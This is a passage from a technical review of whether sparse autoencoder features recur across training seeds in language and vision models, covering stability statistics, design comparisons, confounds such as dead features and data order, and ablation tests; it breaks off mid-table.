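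The decline also slowed as they added seeds. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the data much better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features would stay unmatched however many SAEs they trained. But nine runs are too few to tell a unique feature from a rare one. A feature that appears in one run in twenty would be missing from all eight other runs about two-thirds of the time.

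Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs do not uncover a universal set of features, and that we should treat a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations. Their experiment supports the second claim more directly than the first, because it shows that this training procedure does not reliably produce the same dictionary. The network could still have a definite set of underlying features that both runs partly missed, as happened with some of the planted dictionaries.

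### Ninety-six runs

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a feature is shared with a probability. Its main experiment uses 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 entries, k = 64 and a billion tokens of web text. The activations come from the residual stream at layer 7. The residual stream is the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. For each feature i in one SAE, the reappearance probability is

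p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs that contain a match for feature i) / 95

Here two features match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Encoder weights are not compared, and several features can share the same match, although one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched features.

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, meaning that we would expect to find about 75% of features again in one more run. We should therefore compare it with Paulo and Belrose's 42% for two runs rather than their 35% for nine. The gap is large, but the two experiments differ in the network, the part of the layer, the dictionary size and the matching rule. The matching rule alone could account for much of the gap, since the encoder test removed nearly all the matches in Jedryszek and Crook's experiment on handwritten digits.

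Features recurred in other runs at an average rate of 0.75, but the rate varied widely between features. About 52% were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% fell in between, so dividing features into reproducible ones and accidents would leave more than a third of the dictionary unclassified. Another table in the same paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for what appear to be the same settings, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

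A control experiment applied the same procedure to a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of matching thresholds. The SAEs in the control also saw their training data in the same order as each other, so a shared order cannot produce high agreement without some structure in the activations.

The most recent replication, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), used three seeds per model and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. With k = 64 and dictionaries about 16 times as wide as the activations, 64% of features were stable on Pythia 70M, 67% on Pythia 160M, 56% on Pythia 410M and 57% on GPT-2 small. The last two figures come from training runs of 500 million tokens, half as long as the others. To test whether crowded dictionaries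 might match by chance, Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other, and no pair reached 0.7.

### Sparsity and training time

TopK dictionaries trained with different seeds share fewer features as k grows. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia 160M. On GPT-2 small, the proportion of stable features fell from 62% at k = 32 to 50% at k = 80. Lim and colleagues saw a much steeper drop on Pythia 70M, from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

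At k = 256, 69% of the features never fired, compared with less than 2% at the lower settings. A dead feature is unlikely to have a counterpart. But when Lim and colleagues counted only the features that fired, the stable share was still just 16%. In case 0.7 was too strict for these dictionaries, they also tried a threshold based on how similar randomly chosen features were. The share of matched features rose to between 13% and 15%, far below the 66% to 84% for the smaller values of k.

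The spark condition suggests another reason, which they did not test. An activation of Pythia 70M has 512 numbers, so the spark of a dictionary is at most 513. Uniqueness requires the spark to exceed 2k, so k = 256 is the largest k at which even an ideal dictionary could give every activation a unique code. The spark would then exceed 2k by only 1, and a small reconstruction error would eliminate that margin.

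Dictionaries trained with different seeds become more similar with longer training. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as either stable or unstable at k = 64, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. In the GPT-2 experiments, though, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens, while the stable share kept rising slowly. That run was ten times as long as the main one, but its unstable share was only about two percentage points lower.

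Reconstruction error is a poor guide to when an SAE's dictionary has settled, so training that stops when the error flattens may stop far too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by the twentieth pass through the data. At that point, dictionaries from different seeds agreed no better than random ones, but their agreement kept rising for more than a thousand passes, to a mean maximum cosine of 0.73. Liu also reports that agreement between seeds lags behind reconstruction error in three Pythia models.

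Differences in training may also explain a conflict between two studies of the same layer of Pythia 70M. Jedryszek and Crook found that fewer than 10% of features in ordinary TopK SAEs had a decoder neighbour with similarity above 0.7 in another run, and fewer than 2% passed the strict test that includes the encoder. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features matched by decoder direction at k = 64. The dictionaries in the first study were twice as wide, at 16,384 entries, but width probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Short training would also produce low agreement between runs, and other details of the training recipe might too.

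### Width and depth

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. An early account by EleutherAI, where both work, describes two seeds for each dictionary size. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* covers three dictionary sizes at three layers in each of three models, and its results are less uniform. The table gives five of the nine combinations of model and layer. The three figures in each cell are for dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 entries.

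| Model and layer | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 34%, 36%, 39% | 22%, 16%, 9% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 10 | 48%, 47%, 43% | 3%, 4%, 4% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 42%, 56%, 63% | 14%, 11%, 5% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 51%, 57%, 32% | 6%, 10%, 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68%, 63%, 51% | 0.5%, 0.8%, 2% |

Between the smallest and largest widths, the stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, which fits Paulo and Belrose's trend, and rose in the fourth layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M. The unstable share rose in five cases and fell in four. Greater width therefore usually reduces agreement, but the amount varies.

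The number of stable features can grow even as their percentage falls. At layer 10 of GPT-2 small, 48% of a 16,384-entry dictionary was stable, or about 7,900 features, compared with 43% of a 65,536-entry dictionary, or about 28,400. Even at layer 7 of Pythia 160M, where nearly half of the largest dictionary was unstable, the number of stable features rose from about 8,400 to 20,700. For someone who wants a vocabulary, a wide dictionary offers more reproducible entries but also many more that aren't reproducible.

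Shrinking the dictionary has the opposite effect. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, which left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive in one SAE with k = 40. The strictly shared fraction of live features rose from under 2% to about 35%. The number of shared features grew much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that the penalty helps mainly by bringing the dictionary closer to a good size, but they did not test this by training smaller SAEs without the penalty.

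Depth has no consistent effect either. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers of Pythia 160M, with less in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, instability generally fell with depth. MLP dictionaries overlapped more across seeds than residual-stream dictionaries in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

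### The dispute over TopK

Researchers disagree about whether TopK makes dictionaries more or less repeatable than the older ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Gated SAEs, which decide whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, also overlapped more than TopK SAEs. The ReLU result agreed with earlier work by Leask and colleagues and by Braun and colleagues, who found that more than 90% of features recurred in smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2.

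Their 2026 version adds a possible reason. A TopK encoder is discontinuous because when two features have nearly equal scores for the last of the k places, a tiny change can switch one off and the other on. In a ReLU encoder, a feature fades to zero instead. TopK's jumps could make an already non-convex loss harder to optimise and leave different runs in different local minima.

Song and colleagues found the reverse, with TopK autoencoders more consistent across seeds than ReLU ones. They trained seven autoencoder designs on the residual stream of Pythia 160M, using three seeds for each, and scored them by PW-MCC, the average absolute cosine similarity between features matched one-to-one across seeds. TopK scored 0.82, Gated 0.74 and ReLU 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK scored 0.79 and ReLU 0.57.

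*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports Paulo and Belrose's finding on stability but also shows the drawbacks of stability. It compares five designs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more than k features and another fewer. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero.

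| Design | Active features (L0) | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
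| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With a little over 60 active features, the ReLU SAE was far more stable than the TopK SAE but left 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. Poor reconstruction does not fully explain the stability, though. The ReLU SAE needed 91 active features to reconstruct the activations about as well as the TopK SAE did with 32, but it was still more stable, at 76% against 62%. JumpReLU did better than either at the high end of reconstruction quality. It matched the best TopK reconstruction with 60% of its features stable, compared with 50% for TopK, but used 13 more active features.

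Song and colleagues got a low score for ReLU on Pythia, a mean maximum cosine of 0.47. Their measure differs from a count of matches above 0.7, but that can't fully explain the result. In the GPT-2 experiment, at least 81% of the ReLU features had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, so in an average run at least 77% of them had a cosine of 0.7 or more. This puts the mean maximum cosine on GPT-2 above 0.54, and the true figure must be a good deal higher. The Pythia dictionaries therefore did agree less. The ranking of designs on GPT-2 stayed the same across the thresholds in the sweep, so it didn't depend on the choice of 0.7.

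Dictionary width is even less likely to explain the opposite rankings of the designs in the Pythia and GPT-2 comparisons, since both used 16,384 entries and activations of 768 numbers. Width may still help explain the very high overlap in the earlier, smaller ReLU dictionaries.

Tuning probably explains some of the 0.34 gap between TopK and ReLU. Song and colleagues chose the setting with the highest agreement for each design. For TopK on Pythia that was k = 20, the smallest value they tried, and the other studies all found that agreement is higher when k is small. A comparison at k = 64 would probably have favoured TopK less. For ReLU, the best setting was the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher, but we can't tell by how much.

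Dead features are a better explanation. When a feature in a plain ReLU SAE stops firing, it gets no further training signal and keeps its current direction. If two dictionaries contain thousands of these leftover directions, matching pairs them more or less at random, and even the best pairing in 768 dimensions would give cosines of only about 0.14. If the live features match at 0.9, a dictionary with 44% of its features alive would score 0.47 overall, even though those live features are highly reproducible.

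The evidence fits this account. Song and colleagues report more dead features in their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs than in their TopK and Gated ones. The published version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), attributes the low ReLU score largely to features that seldom fire and match poorly. In the GPT-2 experiments, training included an extra loss term to revive dead features, and only 0.3% of the features in the sparser ReLU SAE were unstable. A dead feature stuck in a random direction would have counted as unstable, so that SAE must have had very few of them. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), Paulo and Belrose suggested in the public discussion of their paper that different rates of feature death might explain part of the conflict.

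The choice of network also confounds the comparison. Both studies that favour ReLU compared the designs on GPT-2, while the study that favours TopK used Pythia and Gemma, and the number of dead features in an SAE depends partly on the network. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* traces feature death to a few activation dimensions that are large on every input, which can leave most of a dictionary stuck inactive before training starts. One measurement of this bias, taken in advance, predicted death rates. The same ReLU recipe could therefore produce few dead features on one network and many on another.

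Most plausibly, ReLU SAEs agree well when most of their features stay alive, while TopK SAEs keep more features alive but agree less as k rises. A direct test would train both designs on GPT-2 and Pythia, at equal reconstruction as well as equal sparsity, and score only the live features. In the published version of their paper, Song and colleagues claim only that TopK is the most consistent design by their measure, not the best overall, and they note that it can be sensitive to its settings. They also saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency. The JumpReLU results on GPT-2 fit this finding, but the contrast between ReLU and TopK there does not.

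### Cosines and the position of the origin

All these comparisons depend on angles measured from the origin, the point where every number in an activation is zero. Activations in a language model usually cluster some distance from this point. Brzozowski and Chung compare the effect to looking at a distant galaxy, where two stars can be far apart and still lie in almost the same direction from Earth.

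To see how large the effect can be, take two vectors that share an offset of length c and otherwise point in perpendicular directions, each with length 1. The cosine between them is

cos = c² / (1 + c²)

With no offset, the cosine is 0, as it should be for two unrelated vectors. An offset of 0.75 raises it to 0.36, and an offset slightly above 1.5 raises it past 0.7, so they would count as the same feature under the usual rule.

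Brzozowski and Chung measured how much the shared offset adds to the similarity between cluster centres, which some SAE designs use as starting points for their decoder directions. Subtracting this offset, the mean activation, removed almost all of the apparent similarity. The average cosine between two centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 on layer 6 of Pythia 160M, and from 0.298 to −0.001 on DINOv2, an image model.

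The risk is greatest for methods that keep their directions close to the data. It is smaller for an ordinary SAE, because its decoder directions usually start at random and its constant b can absorb the offset. The 96 SAEs for GPT-2 also received activations with the mean already removed, so this artefact is unlikely to account for their average reappearance probability of 0.75. But it can distort a comparison between an ordinary SAE and a design whose directions begin at uncentred cluster centres, because some of the second design's agreement comes from the offset.

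### Which kind of randomness a study varies

In SAE training, a seed can control both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Paulo and Belrose varied the starting weights but kept the order fixed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and Lim and colleagues did the same. Brzozowski and Chung checked the published code of Song and colleagues and found that it also varies only the weights.

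In 2025, Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs, which build decoder directions from cluster centres. They started every run with the same decoder and varied the order of the data. Two dictionaries that start out identical may end up alike because neither has moved far. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs that start far apart move towards each other. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

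Even ordinary TopK SAEs learn much more similar features when their runs share a starting point. When Brzozowski and Chung started two runs from separate random dictionaries, the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching was 0.80 on Pythia 160M and 0.57 on the image model DINOv2. When both runs started from the same cluster centres, it rose to 0.89 and 0.93. The large gain in repeatability on DINOv2 required no change to the SAE's design or loss.

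The same problem can arise by accident. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed to initialise every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably depended on the common seed.

Brzozowski and Chung checked for real convergence by measuring the distance between two runs throughout training, using TopK SAEs with 4,096 entries trained on Pythia 160M. The runs started from unrelated weights. The mean cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between an entry in one run and its nearest neighbour in the other fell steadily and reached about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. The data clearly led both runs towards similar, though not identical, dictionaries.

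But a fixed data order may have increased the agreement. Two SAEs that receive the same examples in the same order get similar updates throughout training, and Lim and colleagues think this probably made their seeds easier to match. They did not retrain with the data in a different order, so the size of the effect is unknown. Two laboratories working independently would normally differ in data order as well as starting weights, and often in the choice and amount of text. Their dictionaries could well agree less than any of the dictionaries in these controlled experiments.

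## Which features recur and which do not

Each dictionary in the retraining experiments contains many features that recur in nearly every run and a smaller number that hardly ever do. Inspection of the two groups suggests that a researcher who trained a few SAEs and kept only the recurring features as a vocabulary would discard some meaningful features and keep others for the wrong reasons.

### Frequency explains only part of it

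Song and colleagues sorted the features of a TopK SAE for Pythia 160M by how often they fired, then measured how closely each one matched its counterpart in another run.

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
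| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

Similarity rises steadily with frequency. Song and colleagues attribute this to a pattern they had seen in their planted data, where common features got far more dictionary entries than rare ones. But the first and last rows of the table together contain only 160 features, and similarity varies much more within rows than between them. If the spreads are standard deviations, the frequency bands account for only about 6% of the variance in similarity.

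Lim and colleagues found a similarly weak link between frequency and stability when they tried to predict stability from a single training run. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Pythia 70M, frequency alone scored 0.61, the average strength of a feature when it fires scored 0.78, and the damage to reconstruction from removing it scored 0.80. The best single predictor, at 0.82, was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Six statistics together scored 0.87, and dropping frequency from the six made no difference. They excluded features that fired less than about 76 times per million tokens, for which frequency may matter most, but these made up only 3% of the dictionary.

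Two studies of GPT-2 small seem to disagree about whether stable features fire more often. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Lim and colleagues found that frequency predicted stability no better than chance. Both results could hold if a few very common features raised the stable average while the typical stable feature fired no more often than the typical unstable one. The difference could also come from the studies' use of different layers and texts.

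### Orphans with good explanations

In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, how often a feature fired only partly predicted whether it recurred. The most frequent features had counterparts in all eight other runs, and the rarest had none. Yet a significant number of orphans, the features with no counterparts, fired more often than the average feature with eight.

Some orphans also have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation for each feature and then use it to guess which of 200 texts activated the feature. Half of the texts did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average explanation scored 0.72. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The feature it was paired with in the other run had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words,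 often in languages other than English.

Paulo and Belrose picked this extreme example because the explanation was good in one run and poor in the other. Most features without a close match had low or average explanation scores, and features that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average. Still, a significant fraction of the features found in only one run had high scores, so any single dictionary probably lacks some features that a researcher would want.

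An orphan and its partner usually represent different ideas, rather than the same idea in slightly different directions. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate the similarity of matched features' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. The model rated only 20 pairs in each band, but the difference is too large for sampling to explain.

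### Word fragments and phrases

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares the explanations of stable and unstable features in its GPT-2 dictionaries, separating the two groups by its 95% and 5% cut-offs for reappearance. It keeps only explanations that predict a feature's activity with more than 70% accuracy. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the remaining explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32% respectively. Typical unstable features fire on words that begin with "Tor" or "wr", or on patterns of punctuation. Typical stable features fire on reflexive pronouns, on "no longer" and similar negations, or on phrases that refer back to something mentioned earlier. After seeing 100 explanations with anonymous labels, GPT-5 sorted 100 new ones into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

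Most features for word fragments in this comparison are stable, although they make up a larger share of the unstable group. Explanations mention substrings for about 740 of the 6,547 stable features and about 400 of the 1,020 unstable ones. The contrast fades quickly as features recur more often. Among features that reappear in 5% to 10% of runs, explanations mention phrases as often as substrings, at about 21% each.

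One unstable feature suggests a reason for the pattern. It fires on words that start with letter combinations such as "wa", "por" and "po", which have little in common. A dictionary of 16,384 entries may be too small to give every rare word beginning its own entry, so each run may group several together, and there is no reason to expect two runs to form the same groups. This is speculative, but it fits the shortage of entries for rare features in Song and colleagues' planted data.

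### Removing each group

Stable features contribute more than unstable ones to both reconstruction and next-token prediction. In a test on the GPT-2 dictionaries, the experimenters encoded activations, masked a random sample of stable or unstable features by setting them to zero, and decoded the rest. Unstable features fire less often, so the experimenters masked four times as many of them. Based on average firing rates, this removes about 1.6 times as many individual activations as masking the stable sample does. Even so, explained variance fell only slightly when they masked unstable features, and much further when they masked stable ones. When they inserted the damaged reconstructions into GPT-2, masking stable features also harmed next-token prediction far more than masking unstable ones.

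The test controls for how often features fire but not for how strongly. Stable features more often have very large activations, and removing a large activation damages a reconstruction more, whatever the feature means. An average over ordinary text also gives little weight to a feature that matters only in unusual contexts, such as legal citations. So unstable features contribute little on average, but some could still matter a great deal where they fire. When the same team briefly trained a dictionary assembled from recurring features, some of the features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

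### The same region with different axes

A feature can fail to recur because the next run learns no features in that part of activation space, or because it divides that part into features differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* argues that the second explanation is often right. It first measures how many dimensions the unstable features occupy.

Suppose we place the decoder directions of all the unstable features in one run side by side, as the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular axes for these directions and gives each axis a singular value σₖ, which is larger if the directions extend further along it. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares pₖ that sum to 1, and the effective rank is

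effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

The effective rank is 2 if two axes have equal shares, but about 1.4 if their shares are 0.9 and 0.1, because the directions then lie mostly along one axis. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, depending on the cut-off for instability, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features.

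The next step tests whether the unstable features of different runs occupy the same dimensions. We take the r most important axes from run A's unstable features and ask how much of run B's unstable features they capture:

share captured = ‖P_A X_B‖² / ‖X_B‖²

X_B is the matrix of run B's unstable directions, and P_A projects each direction onto run A's r axes. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. Run B's own r leading axes give the highest possible share, so they serve as the benchmark. Averaged over pairs from the 96 runs, run A's axes captured nearly as large a share as run B's own. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well in another.

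The proposed explanation is that runs find the same region but learn different axes within it. In a plane, for example, one run might learn directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another might learn directions at 30 and 120 degrees. An activation of length 2 at 60 degrees is then 1 unit of the 0-degree direction plus 1.73 of the 90-degree direction in the first run, and 1.73 units of the 30-degree direction plus 1 of the 120-degree direction in the second. Both descriptions are exact, use two entries and have the same L1 penalty, so the loss is the same for both.

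These two dictionaries would still count as matching, because the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87. With more dimensions, the mismatch can be complete. In four dimensions, one run could learn the coordinate axes and another the directions (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). No cosine between the two sets is above 0.5, so every feature would be an orphan, even though both sets span the same space.

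Sparse data can remove this freedom. If many activations lie exactly at 0 degrees, the first run can reconstruct them with one entry, but the second can't reconstruct them exactly because it would need a negative amount of its 120-degree direction. Training would then favour the first pair of axes. The ambiguity therefore arises only when the underlying features of a region seldom occur alone, as in the planted plane of the synthetic experiments.

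The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than these pictures suggest. A region with 450 to 500 effective dimensions takes up more than half of the space, so unstable features are only loosely confined. The singular-value test compares only the overall spread of two sets of directions. If each run drew its unstable directions at random from the same uneven distribution, with no fixed features behind them, axes borrowed from one set would fit the other just as well. The test supports a shared region, but it cannot show that the region contains a definite set of features that each run has divided differently.

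Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, which is also hard to reconcile with the rotation account. They had expected the opposite, because every run should find an isolated direction, while a crowded region leaves room for different choices of axes. To check that these features weren't simply matching any nearby direction, they compared when the features fired. A stable feature's activity had a median correlation of 0.90 with its best match in another run, and at most 0.03 with the second-best match. They take this as evidence against the shared-region account. But they tested stable features, so the result mainly shows that stable matches are genuine. Unstable features could still result from different choices of axes.

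### Concepts with more than one dimension

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer a related explanation, which is that some concepts may not have a single direction. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that activations for the days of the week form a ring, and that activations for colours lie on a curved surface with hue running around it. They call such shapes manifolds. The model seems to use them, because gradually moving an activation from one value of a concept to the next changed the model's predictions smoothly.

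An SAE can represent a manifold with a small group of entries that together span the space containing it. The same entries then fire for every point, in different proportions. Alternatively, the SAE can tile the manifold, so that each entry fires on only one stretch. Either way, many dictionaries are equally good. For example, eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart cover a ring equally well wherever the first one is placed. Bhalla and colleagues therefore regard differences between runs as a natural result of describing a curved object with a list of directions. Paulo and Belrose had raised the same possibility.

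The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama mixed the two strategies. Across five SAE designs, reconstructing a manifold took many more dictionary entries than the manifold had dimensions, and the entries overlapped. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the final digit, each firing on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. The designs differed in how they divided up the days of the week.

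Their main experiments vary the design, width and sparsity of the SAE but not the seed, so they make the explanation plausible without testing it directly. A flat ring would also produce few orphans. If we rotate the eight directions by half a step, each is 22.5 degrees from the nearest original direction, with a cosine of 0.92. Standard matching would count all eight as shared even though each now fires on a different stretch of the ring. So for simple shapes, we should expect features that match in direction but differ in meaning. Orphans would require shapes that curve through more dimensions. How freely an SAE can divide a shape should also depend on the concept. The days of the week form seven clusters, which give an SAE an obvious way to divide the ring, while temperature has no natural boundaries.

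If this explanation is right, researchers should look for stable groups of features instead of stable individual ones. Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups by analysing which features often fire together or exclude each other, since features on the same manifold need not point in similar directions. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed another for uncertainty in scientific writing. They consider the method an unreliable workaround, for use until someone designs a tool that looks for manifolds directly.

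### Networks that have learned nothing

A randomly initialised network offers a check on all of this, because it has learned nothing from text. Any result that looks equally good on such a network cannot be evidence of what training taught the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. Its title alludes to a brain-imaging study in which a common analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised networks and calculate

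p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Automatic explanations do badly on this kind of check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, and with versions that had random numbers of a similar size in place of the learned weights. A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE, then used them to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for these judgements were close for random and trained networks, especially in the larger models.

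The explanations may still have been correct. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn an easily explained feature for that word. When Heap and colleagues replaced the vector for each word with fresh noise every time it occurred, the explanation scores fell to near chance. In random networks, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Explanation scores are high in both cases because features that are easy to describe score well, however simple they are.

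Recurrence distinguishes trained networks from random ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, features from the SAEs for a random GPT-2 seldom recurred, though they could still get high explanation scores. The low recurrence is slightly surprising, because features for single words should be easy to find again. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the SAEs had only 16,384 entries, so different runs may have combined different tokens. The experiment used one random GPT-2, so the formal test could not give a p-value below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 would take 19 random networks. But the drop in stability was so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

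Randomising the SAE instead of the network shows that high scores on other standard tests also don't require reproducible features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs in which either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights. When a classifier used five features to detect a concept, these SAEs scored only 3% to 8% below fully trained ones. Two random decoders would have almost no directions in common, so an SAE can do well on this test even if almost none of its dictionary would recur with another seed.

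### What recurrence is evidence for

Sparse autoencoders showed little convergence on the random GPT-2, which lacks the structure that training creates. This supports Brzozowski and Chung's view that convergence from different starting points is evidence about the data. The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* goes further and recommends recurrence as a "practical faithfulness filter", a way to select features that reflect what the network represents, but the evidence for that is weaker.

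An SAE trained to reduce squared error gains most from learning directions that are common and strong, so different runs will tend to find them whether or not later layers of the network use them. This is consistent with the best predictors of stability, which include a feature's strength and its contribution to reconstruction. The masking test suggests that the network does rely on stable features as a group. But the test removed random samples of features, so it does not show that any particular stable feature matters.

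Features can also recur because every SAE makes the same mistake, as in Dorrell's analysis of "dog" and "labrador". The statistics that predict whether a feature is stable change during training. Lim and colleagues fitted their six-statistic predictor to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens. It scored 0.94 on those SAEs but only 0.70 on SAEs trained on a billion tokens, partly because many more features were stable in the latter.

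A feature's failure to recur is also poor evidence that it is meaningless. The orphan for country names in legal citations describes a real pattern in the text, which another run may not have learned or may have spread across several dictionary entries.

Two features with closely matching decoder directions may still affect the network differently. In tests on vision models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), removing either feature changed the model's output in the same way for at most 70% of matched pairs.

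## Whether matched features do the same work

A feature's decoder direction shows what the feature adds to an activation, but not when. Suppose two SAEs for the same image model each contain a feature with the same direction, but one fires on tigers and the other on tabby cats. Matching by direction would pair them, because the cosine between their directions is 1. Yet they need different labels, and removing one changes the model's output on different images than removing the other.

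### What a matching direction leaves out

To remove, or ablate, a feature, researchers subtract its contribution fᵢ(x)·dᵢ from the activation and run the rest of the network on what is left. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li works out how much the contributions of two matched features differ. The formula adds up the squared distance between the contributions over many image patches and divides it by the squared size of the first feature's contributions:

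layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, and ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations, each written as a list with one number per patch. ρ is 1 if the features fire on the same patches in the same proportions, and 0 if they never fire together. The ratio r is the norm of the second list divided by the norm of the first, so it is 2 if the second feature fires twice as strongly. The formula comes from expanding the square, where 1 and r² are the squared sizes of the two contributions and the last term is their overlap.

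Two features can have the same direction (c = 1) and overall strength (r = 1) but only partly overlapping activations (ρ = 0.8). The error is then 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, so if we remove the second feature instead of the first, the squared discrepancy is 40% of the squared size of the contribution we meant to remove.

The formula also shows that the usual threshold for a match is lenient, because features that only just reach it are poor substitutes for each other. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². At the threshold, where c is 0.7, the error is therefore at least 0.51, even when both features fire on exactly the same patches.

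### Removing a feature and its match

Li then tested whether matched features have the same effect on a network's output, using two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings that differ in the encoder, the layer or the dictionary size. In each setting, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with different seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the order of the data. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and found their one-to-one partners in the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

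For each pair, Li removed the first feature from every patch at one layer and recorded how the encoder's final output changed. Li then removed the partner instead and compared the two changes. A pair passes if the squared difference between the changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. A partner that caused the same change at half the size would barely pass. Li computed the scores on 500 images that were not used to train the SAEs.

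| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average features active per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
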